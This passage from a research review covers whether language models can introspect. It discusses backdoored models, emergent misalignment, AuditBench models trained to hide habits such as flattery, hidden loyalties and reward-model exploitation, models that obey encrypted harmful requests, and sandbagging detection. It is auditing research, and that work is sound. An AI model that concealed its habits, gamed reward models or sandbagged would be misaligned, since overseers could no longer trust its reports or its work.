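| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself far better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B explained it, especially on whole activations, which were unlike the training examples. It also learned faster than Qwen, reaching 71% of its final score on one measure with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

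However, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues conclude that similar models make better explainers. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained the conversion between the two models' activations. Much of an outsider's trouble therefore seems to come from reading activations in an unfamiliar format, and extra training can partly overcome this difficulty. These experiments support a large advantage for closely related models over less similar ones, but no clear advantage for a model over the one most similar to it.

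In a second task, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations while it processed a sentence. For example, they might run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but insert activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change and, if so, to what. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right in 64.0% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen were right in 54.1%. For changes inside Llama, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Without training, both models scored 5% or less on themselves.

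The researchers also trained explainers without the inserted activations. Qwen still scored 59.9% about itself and Llama 45.2%, each higher than the other model scored about it with the activations. So roughly half of the advantage comes from something other than reading the inserted activations, most likely the explainer's ability to predict its own answers. Binder and colleagues studied this kind of self-prediction, and the similarity objection applies to it too.

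In the last task, models predicted whether removing a hint from an exam question would change a model's answer. Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, with 33.1% of predictions exactly right against 18.2%. Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. But they had hypothesised that a model would explain itself better than other models could, and on this task that was true only of Qwen.

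Without special training, a model that seems to read its activations may just be inferring its answers from the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was given sentences labelled according to its own activations and learned to label new ones. A simple classifier given only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, predicted some of these labels as well as the model did. When the researchers removed the connection between other labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy on those labels fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

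### Introspect-Bench

The most favourable results for models without special training come from Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests by Naphade and colleagues. Three are the word-prediction, ethical-dilemma and prompt-matching tasks. The fourth is a guessing game in which a model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

Models were generally better at these tasks when the behaviour was their own than when it was another model's (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time). This is a weaker test than cross-prediction because the other models had no training on the model they were predicting. A model that predicted every model by imagining what it would write itself would do best on itself, without any privileged access. The guessing game is especially open to this objection, since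 two copies of a model naturally associate the same clues with the same words. The game is also too easy to separate the models well, with every score above 90%.

The experiment on ethical dilemmas includes a better control. Naphade and colleagues compared three sets of probabilities: the model's choices after written reasoning, its predictions of those choices, and its immediate answers to the dilemmas. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so the predictions were not just its first reactions. But asking a model to predict a considered choice may simply make it answer more cautiously, which could bring its answer closer to the reasoned probabilities. Asking it what a careful adviser would choose would help to test this.

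To see how self-prediction might arise without being taught, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to each of 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50. The model became better at predicting the first or second word of its response, though it had never trained on questions asking for such predictions. Because the words were random, it couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge. But once training has linked a prompt to a word, any question that contains the prompt may lead the model to produce that word. This is a plausible explanation of how models come to predict themselves, and it is very close to what the critics of Binder and colleagues proposed. The experiment had no second model trained on the same words, so it can't show whether an outsider would have learned them equally well.

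The researchers also examined Qwen3-32B's internal states as it handled the dilemmas. They applied the output head to the states at each layer and found that the prediction and the immediate answer began to diverge at layer 60, near the top of the network. At that layer, the last token's attention was spread more evenly over the prompt when the model was predicting its choice than when it was answering immediately. Copying this more even attention pattern into the immediate-answer run produced 23.9% of the shift from the immediate answer to the prediction.

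Naphade and colleagues call this pattern "attention diffusion" and suggest that it leads the model to read the dilemma more broadly. That may well improve the prediction, but it is different from the model having access to itself. The pattern also accounts for less than a quarter of the shift, and without a comparison with other rewordings of the question, it's hard to say whether it has anything to do with self-prediction in particular.

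### Where the advantage appears

A model's advantage over outsiders is clearest in predicting its own short answers after training, describing its internal features, and predicting the effects of replacing its activations. The activations that precede a factual answer give it a slight advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour help others predict it more than outside models' explanations do. Studies have found no advantage for grammar, temperature or success in mathematics, and *Would this change your answer?* found none for predicting the effects of edits to a prompt.

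Training explains only part of this pattern. Several of the negative results come from models not trained for the task, but Xiao and colleagues trained their models and still found no advantage. Another factor is how much a model's behaviour differs from that of other models.

Blandfort and Pawar measured this factor directly in a study of 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour, such as bias and giving in to pressure. They estimated the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

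$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 4% for success in academic subjects and as high as 97% for following company policies while carrying out tasks.

Models did not know themselves better on the kinds of behaviour that were more model-specific. Demographic bias in decisions was one of the most model-specific kinds, yet models predicted it no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

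A model's peculiarities therefore have to exist and be available when it answers. As Blandfort and Pawar suggested, its activations may contain its next answer, but they don't contain a rate across many situations. This account fits most of the results, but it doesn't separate self-knowledge from similarity, because a closely related model may have much the same activations. That could help auditors. If Llama 3 8B can explain Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B can explain itself, an auditor could use a trusted related model instead of relying on the one under investigation.

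## Models that describe habits they were never told they have

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, with no descriptions of it in the data, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives an example from the study in which a model trained on risky choices was asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". Results like this seem to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a rate across many situations isn't present in any single forward pass. If they are right, a model shouldn't be able to describe its general tendencies without training on such descriptions.

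### Risky bets, insecure code and backdoors

In the lottery experiment, each training example offers a risky option and a safe one, and the model learns to pick the risky one, though nothing in the example labels it as risky. The researchers ask their questions in a new conversation, so the model can't reread its choices and draw a conclusion from them. As a control, they train another model to pick the safe options. Both models train on the same kinds of gambles, so if one describes itself as bold and the other as cautious, the difference must come from the choices they learned to make.

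Betley and colleagues also trained models to write code with security flaws. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), such a model can state, "The code I write is insecure." Other models learned a game in which they had to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these three experiments on open models. The table shows how often the models described their habit correctly.

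| Habit | Model | Tiny adapter in one layer | Larger adapter in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
| Eliciting "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Eliciting "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

Many of the questions were easy, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For another, the model had to pick which of ten words it wanted the user to say. Still, the scores are far above the 10–22% that Bozoukov and colleagues got when they gave a model the internal change associated with the wrong habit.

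The tiny adapter has rank 1, so in the formula $h = W_0x + BAx$, $B$ is a single column and $Ax$ is a single number. The adapter can therefore only add a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's output. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters of rank 64 in Gemma 3 12B behaved in nearly the same way. An adapter trained on lottery choices added almost the same direction to a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar as to a training example. For a model trained to be safe, the tokens closest to that direction included "cautious", words for "reduce" in several languages, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet".

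Wang and colleagues think the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them in many tasks. Fine-tuning pushes its activations towards one of these concepts, which changes both its choices and its answers about itself. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-report is at least partly introspective. Another possible explanation is that this shift makes the model more likely to say "risky" about anything. Asking the same model how much risk someone else would take would help to decide between these explanations. If the shift affects only how the model represents itself, its answers about other people should stay the same.

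Habits that depend on a condition are harder for models to report. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Betley and colleagues' models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It learned this almost perfectly, yet it was worse than the original model at saying whether it had a backdoor. Even the specially trained reporting method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) recovers statements like "I switch to French" but not the condition that triggers the switch, so an auditor wouldn't learn when to expect the behaviour.

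### Preferences chosen at random

A model can produce a one-word label such as "risk-seeking" by luck, or because training made it more likely to use that word in general. In May 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues set a harder task by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences defined by five numbers. They used 100 characters, each choosing between two products of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos. Each product had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight for each attribute. They showed the models only the products and which one the character chose.

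A version with three attributes shows how this works. Suppose the weights are 60 for floor area, −100 for ceiling height and 40 for daylight. Floor area ranges from 50 to 150 square metres, ceiling height from 2.2 to 3.2 metres and daylight from 2 to 10 hours. Each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before it is multiplied by its weight:

$$U(x) = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

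Condo A has 120 square metres, 3.0-metre ceilings and 8 hours of daylight, which rescale to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75. Condo B has 80 square metres, 2.4-metre ceilings and 4 hours of daylight, or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25. Their scores are

$$U(A) = 42 - 80 + 30 = -8, \qquad U(B) = 18 - 20 + 10 = 8$$

In the training example, the character therefore picks B, although most people would prefer A, which is larger and brighter and has higher ceilings. Guessing the weights from ordinary human tastes would give the wrong sign for the most important one. Because the weights are random, such guesses should on average be unrelated to the true values.

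Training may not instil exactly these weights, so the researchers estimate the ones the model really uses. They have it make many choices and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights $w_i$ that best explain them:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + w_3d_3)}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the rescaled value of attribute $i$ for A minus its value for B. In the example, the differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. With fitted weights of 6, −10 and 4, the weighted sum is −1.6, so the model would choose A about 17% of the time. Estimating each weight separately takes choices between many different pairs, because a single choice gives little information about any one weight.

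In a new conversation, the researchers showed each model two products and asked how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to answer with only the five numbers. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the models had learned to use. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The best result they knew of for people reporting their own weights was about 0.8. Correlation does not measure overall scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

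Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. As described earlier, the correlation rose to about 0.7 in both models. This result is more useful, because developers mostly want to know about tendencies they didn't put there, but it does less to rule out guessing. A model with no training data on Valjean's taste in cereal presumably uses common sense to choose for him, which would also help it guess the weights. Some of the gain may come from learning to express such guesses as numbers.

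A model that reports Macbeth's preferences may not be describing itself. It may have learned a fact about Macbeth and used it both to choose as him and to report his preferences. The team later ran similar experiments in which the models chose as themselves rather than as characters, and got similar results.

### Recall or inspection

A person who says "I'm impatient" may have just noticed their impatience, or may be repeating what their family has always told them. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on risky choices might acquire a habit and later detect it, or the training might store the fact "I am risk-seeking" alongside the habit. Betley and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell which had happened, and Plunkett and colleagues accept the same limitation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* credits the preference experiments with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but notes that they don't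 rule out stored self-knowledge.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a thought experiment for distinguishing a report that depends on the model's habit from one that repeats a stored fact. Suppose the model stopped being risk-seeking and nothing else about it changed. Its report would change if it depended on the habit. If the model were repeating a stored fact, it would still call itself risk-seeking. They call this second case "causal bypassing" because the training causes the correct report without the habit playing any part.

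This matters for safety because no training set can supply a correct self-description for every situation a model may meet. A report that depends on the habit itself, rather than on a fact stored during training, is more likely to stay accurate in new situations.

One experiment is to remove the habit and ask the model about itself again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did something close to this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They first fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were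 and asked the models to describe themselves, for example as good or evil, or as honest or dishonest. They scored both the harmfulness of the responses and the self-descriptions from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
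| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and rated themselves close to zero. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, so the self-ratings carry information about behaviour that nobody had described to the models.

But corrective training, unlike the magical change in the thought experiment, can rewrite a stored self-description as easily as it can change behaviour. It may have done the two separately in the trivia results, because the self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness. The gap comes from the two smaller models, which rated themselves nearly harmless while still giving many harmful responses. Part of it may be an artefact, since Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt, while the self-rating is an average. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings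 would still have overestimated how well the training worked.

### Looking for a shared source inside the network

Another approach is to check whether the habit and the report rely on the same weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did worse than chance at this, tending to report the opposite of what they did. The researchers have only a speculative explanation.

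The 32-billion-parameter model learned the habit long before it could describe it accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. None of the training involved self-reports.

Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter layer by layer, and found that the later version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can report its preferences accurately once they are available early enough for the layers that put them into words. This fits the limit on depth in self-simulation, where a result has to exist before later layers can use it. They tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which couldn't report its preferences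 when they trained every layer. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, but training only the later layers did not, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement.

Gemma 4 31B, from a second model family, also reported its preferences accurately only when they were stored early. But its reports improved either together with its choices or not at all, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3.

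The researchers looked directly for a shared source by training 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a character the model had not seen before. In each pair, one adapter was trained on top of the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and gave poor reports, while the other was trained on top of the later version and gave good ones. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with good reports and 0.08 for the others.

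This method doesn't require knowing what is in the report, which would be valuable for claims that nobody can check. It can't yet establish whether any single model's reports are accurate, because the two groups overlap. The groups also differ in how long the underlying model had trained, which could itself affect the similarity. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early version alone, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.20.

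The results are evidence against one form of recall, in which training stores the habit in one place and a separate description of it in another. They don't show that the model observes itself choosing. It could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" once and look it up both when it chooses and when it reports. That can count as inspecting the preference, since the report depends on the same stored fact as the choice. But there may be no decision process to inspect, because the model reports in a separate conversation where it doesn't have to choose.

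### Habits from ordinary training

So far, researchers have trained these habits into models with many consistent examples. Even then, a model doesn't always learn to describe its habit. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before any training, 0.16 after training on example recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

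The model is small, and Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that size matters. The task is also difficult because a model that has learned not to write "garlic" has trouble writing "I avoid garlic". After reinforcement learning, the model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients in only 14% of its answers about what a professional chef would use, down from 93%. The training seems to have suppressed the words everywhere, which would make the model's report about itself unreliable regardless of what it had stored about itself.

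The evidence is worse for tendencies that come from a model's normal development. Blandfort and Pawar described situations to 12 models and asked how often they would, for example, give in to a user's objections or misuse a tool. The average correlation between the models' answers and their actual behaviour was 0.04. When the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.16. Some of the failure comes from models that answer "0%" every time, which gives no information about which situations are riskier. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, but Blandfort and Pawar think most of the remaining signal is general knowledge about AI assistants.

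Personality questionnaires do little better at predicting behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with their behaviour in realistic scenarios and found an inconsistent relationship. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) warns that even agreement can mislead if the questionnaire and the behaviour share a conversation, because the questions may lead the model to act in line with its answers. With stricter controls, only two links between answers and behaviour remained, and both depended on a small subset of the models. In one of the two, a test of implicit bias, the models' behaviour was the opposite of what they said about themselves.

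The difference from the implanted habits is plausible, because training on thousands of lottery choices that all show the same preference can push a model towards a concept it already has a word for. Ordinary training mixes many influences and, as Blandfort and Pawar note, doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Shenoy and colleagues call models' ability to describe their habits without training unreliable even for implanted habits, so they train an adapter to do the reporting.

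## Small adapters that make a model describe its own habits

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives the exact change made by fine-tuning, but as millions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed training the model to describe this difference in words. They called the method Diff Interpretation Tuning and first released it in October 2025.

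### Reading a weight difference

Fine-tuned models rarely come with a reliable description of what they learned, so Goel and colleagues trained models to fit descriptions they had chosen in advance. For "Harry Potter", for example, they had a language model write answers in the style of a Harry Potter fan, then fine-tuned a copy of the base model on those answers. They did this for thousands of topics, then trained one LoRA adapter to make any of these copies answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?"

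In their first test, each of 4,760 fine-tuned models had a topic that it brought up only when the user's message began with a secret code. One model, for example, talked about American basketball when the message began with its code and otherwise answered normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100, with no code in the question. A second language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The Qwen3-4B models averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well on models with kinds of trigger that were absent from its training (4.66 and 4.58).

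With the adapter attached, a layer that receives the input $x$ computes

$$h = W_0x + \Delta W_i\,x + \Delta W_A\,x$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the change from fine-tuning and $\Delta W_A$ is the reporting adapter. The order of the terms doesn't matter, so, as an appendix to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* points out, there are two ways to describe the result. It is a fine-tuned model with a reporting adapter, or it is an interpreter, made of the base model and the adapter, that takes a weight difference as its input. Since the question and the adapter are the same for every model, only $\Delta W_i$ can determine which topic the network names.

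In the second test, each of 8,860 models trained on 100 short stories that spread the content of one news headline across the text without stating it. One headline, for example, was about a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver. A new adapter had to produce the headline. It also did well, but neither adapter worked on the other's task, as these scores for Qwen3-4B show.

| | Models with hidden topics | Models trained on news |
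|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame their training data, which was small and lacked variety. Each adapter's training covered only one kind of fine-tuning and one question, so it did not require a general way of describing a model.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic. The codes had three digits, and the adapters got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. They compare the task to reading a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can easily see that the program can print "yes", but will find it very hard to work out which input makes it do so. They present this explanation as speculation, but it would also help explain why models that can say they have a backdoor usually can't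 name its trigger.

### Training on many kinds of habit

In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of habits, and added a second training stage to discourage invented reports. They found that using larger models helped most.

The researchers built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some models have a constant quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others have a backdoor, always follow a crude rule such as buying the cheapest home, or play a harmful or harmless role. Models in one category give wrong answers on some subject unless the prompt contains a password. To implant a habit, they instructed the base model to show it, used another model to filter the answers, and fine-tuned on those that remained. They also tried to remove superficial clues, for example by rewriting answers that stated the rule they followed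 and by including prompts with the wrong trigger.

Each fine-tuned model $M_i = M \oplus \Delta_i$ then has a known habit $b_i$. The researchers pair it with about 100 general questions $x$, such as whether it behaves unusually on certain prompts, and for each question a correct first-person answer $y$ describing $b_i$. Training leaves $M$ and every $\Delta_i$ unchanged and adjusts only the shared adapter $A$ to minimise

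$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y|x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over models and questions, and $p$ is the probability that the combined network gives to the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Raising the first probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.43. The questions are similar across models but the right answers differ, so the adapter can do well only by using $\Delta_i$.

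This stage shows the adapter correct descriptions and no incorrect ones, and afterwards it often produces fluent descriptions of habits the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues therefore continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They set aside 10% of the fine-tuned models for this, collect the adapter's reports on them, and have a language model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The preferred report $y^+$ in a pair must score at least 7, and the rejected one $y^-$ at least two points less. Some pairs set the true description against a description of an unrelated habit. The standard DPO loss is

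$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the accurate report by 2 and lowers that of the invented one by 3, the bracket equals 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47.

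DPO raised the share of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model. Shenoy and colleagues think it does this by reducing how often the adapter invents habits. That is likely, but the share of correct reports can't confirm it, because that measure doesn't distinguish an adapter that invents habits from one that gives bland answers.

### What the adapters find

The main test was *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 worrying habits, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the habit. The agent succeeds if any guess is right.

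The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter for Llama 3.3 70B. It succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool, which works from outside the model, and 44% with the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter's six-point lead over the outside tool is fairly modest, given that the adapter requires access to the weights and hundreds of specially trained models.

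With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once when the researchers questioned them directly. The adapter can therefore draw out a wide range of habits, but this count overstates how useful the reports are, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which report is correct. AuditBench found that tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, which sometimes couldn't separate that evidence from noise.

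Shenoy and colleagues also tested a language model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during some kinds of training. The language model had 52 habits, all meant to get high scores, and had been further trained to conceal that aim. Across 100 questions, it admitted to 2 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, although the adapter had been trained to elicit only one habit per model. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores. An auditor would most want to know that aim, because it could be used to predict habits that nobody has listed yet.

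Another nine models refused harmful requests in plain text but complied with encrypted ones. A summarising model condensed the adapter's many reports on each model into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts. The reports mentioned compliance with harmful requests but never the encryption. In one successful list, the correct guess came second, after a claim that the model played down medical emergencies, which the adapter often invents.

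Fine-tuning had added all these habits to the adapter's base model. To test whether an adapter can also reveal habits in the base model itself, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as new base models. They fine-tuned each one further to create training models, and taught an adapter to report only the habits added in that step. The original AuditBench habit appeared in 8% of the reports for one model and 10% for the other, compared with none without an adapter. When fine-tuning added the same habits afterwards, the rates were 22% and 26%. An adapter can therefore detect a habit that was present throughout its own training, but less than half as often as one added later. This is a considerable limitation for developers who are mainly worried about the base model.

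### Size and variety

In tests on three Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports about new habits of the kinds the adapter had trained on rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on more categories of habit also helped. For the 14-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained on one category correctly described 20.5% of new habits from the training categories, and one trained on seven described 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of models in each category mattered less. Adapters for Llama 3.3 70B trained on only 40% of the habits did as well on AuditBench as those trained on all of them.

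More worryingly, adding the harmless roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If they are right, its reports depend partly on what it learned about models in general.

### How little the adapter has to add

To measure how much the adapter contributes, Shenoy and colleagues trained progressively smaller versions for Qwen3-14B. The full version has rank 16 and changes every layer. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the full version's performance. Like the tiny adapters that Bozoukov and colleagues used to implant habits, this smaller adapter can only add one steering vector, in an amount that depends on the input.

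The smallest adapter was a single vector (a list of numbers) added at layer 20, the same for every input and every model. With it, models gave correct reports 2.38 times as often as they did with no adapter. One fixed vector is too small to store descriptions of hundreds of habits and can't select among them, so the content of a correct report has to come from the fine-tuned model.

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. They suggest it switches the network into an "introspection mode". Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers, which makes sense if the layers after the adapter are needed to turn that state into words.

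They also examined the internal states of a Qwen3-14B model that had a habit of adding safety warnings to every sentence. They applied the output head to the state at each layer and checked whether the highest-scoring tokens related to hazards and protective gear. Without the adapter, such tokens appeared partway through the network and faded before the final layer. With a rank-1 adapter, they appeared at more positions and sometimes lasted to the final layer, where they could affect the output. This is good evidence that the information was in the model before the adapter was added, at least for this habit, the only one they examined.

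The capacity tests are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem. The vector multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38, but if that rate was below 10% without an adapter, as in the comparison of sizes, it rose to at most 24%. The vector may also have made the models more likely to claim any unusual habit, true or false, which would by itself raise the number of correct reports.

Knowledge of this kind may not count as introspection as Binder and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the model to have an advantage over an outsider. Shenoy and colleagues write in their ICML 2026 abstract that the adapter "induces faithful introspection", but in the full paper they don't claim that it meets Binder and colleagues' definition and leave the question to future work.

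*LoRAcles*, a paper presented at an ICML workshop in the same year, describes a rival method. A LoRAcle is a separately trained language model that takes the weights of someone else's LoRA adapter as input and answers questions about them. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at describing triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. This suggests that a reporting component can describe what a fine-tuned model has learned without running inside it.

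### Does the adapter make the model play a role?

An "introspection mode" sounds like a role. Language models can take on many characters, and developers train them to stay close to one, the helpful assistant. An adapter might get a model to describe its habits by moving it towards a more candid character, or by keeping it closer to the assistant character.

Researchers tested this in August 2026 with the adapters and fine-tuned models that Shenoy and colleagues had released for Llama 3.3 70B. Without any new training, they steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. One such direction, the assistant axis, runs between the default assistant and characters unlike it, such as ghosts and hermits.

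Steering along this axis in either direction didn't improve the reports, with or without the adapter. Steering away from the assistant with the adapter attached made them worse, but it also made the model's writing less coherent, which may fully explain the decline. These results give little support to either version of the idea.

Steering the model towards the character "spy" or "comedian", without any adapter, made it reveal its habits about as often as the adapter did, and sometimes more often. The researchers had expected "spy" to make the model more secretive. Neither direction was derived from examples of self-report, which supports the view that the model already has the information and that more than one kind of intervention can bring it out.

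However, some of the successes from steering towards "spy" may be examples of a habit rather than reports of it. One model had a habit of structuring every explanation as a round trip that ends where it began. When the researchers steered it towards "spy" and asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it compared its conversations to a journey and said that they come "full circle". It may have been describing its habit, or just showing it while talking about something else. A fair comparison would have to separate the two and count false reports. The experiment didn't include AuditBench, whose models were trained not to confess.

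The researchers also tested whether a model with the adapter could be led to claim habits it didn't have. They wrote the first words of its answer and let it continue. When those words suggested the wrong habit, the model nearly always claimed it, and correct reports fell sharply. Even a neutral opening led the base model, which has no implanted habit, to claim one. The same things happened without the adapter. Language models tend to continue whatever text they are given, and the adapter neither created nor removed this weakness.

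### False reports

The adapter's worst fault is a high rate of false positives, which Shenoy and colleagues report even without prompting of this kind. On models without a trained habit, the adapter tends to describe habits from its own training set, most often on the original base model. This isn't surprising, because every model used to train the adapter had a trained habit.

Their results on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, show how much this matters. They applied an adapter to two models from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten other detection methods had failed. It claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. Suppose one model in ten sandbags. Given one such claim, the probability that the model really does is

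$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

The claim raises the probability from 10% to 19%, which may justify a closer look but nothing more. Asking many times would help if the two rates were stable from model to model, but Shenoy and colleagues had few models to compare and no harmless ones. The adapter also got the details wrong. For example, it said a model would fail questions about current events without a password, which closely follows the pattern of the sandbagging models in its training set.

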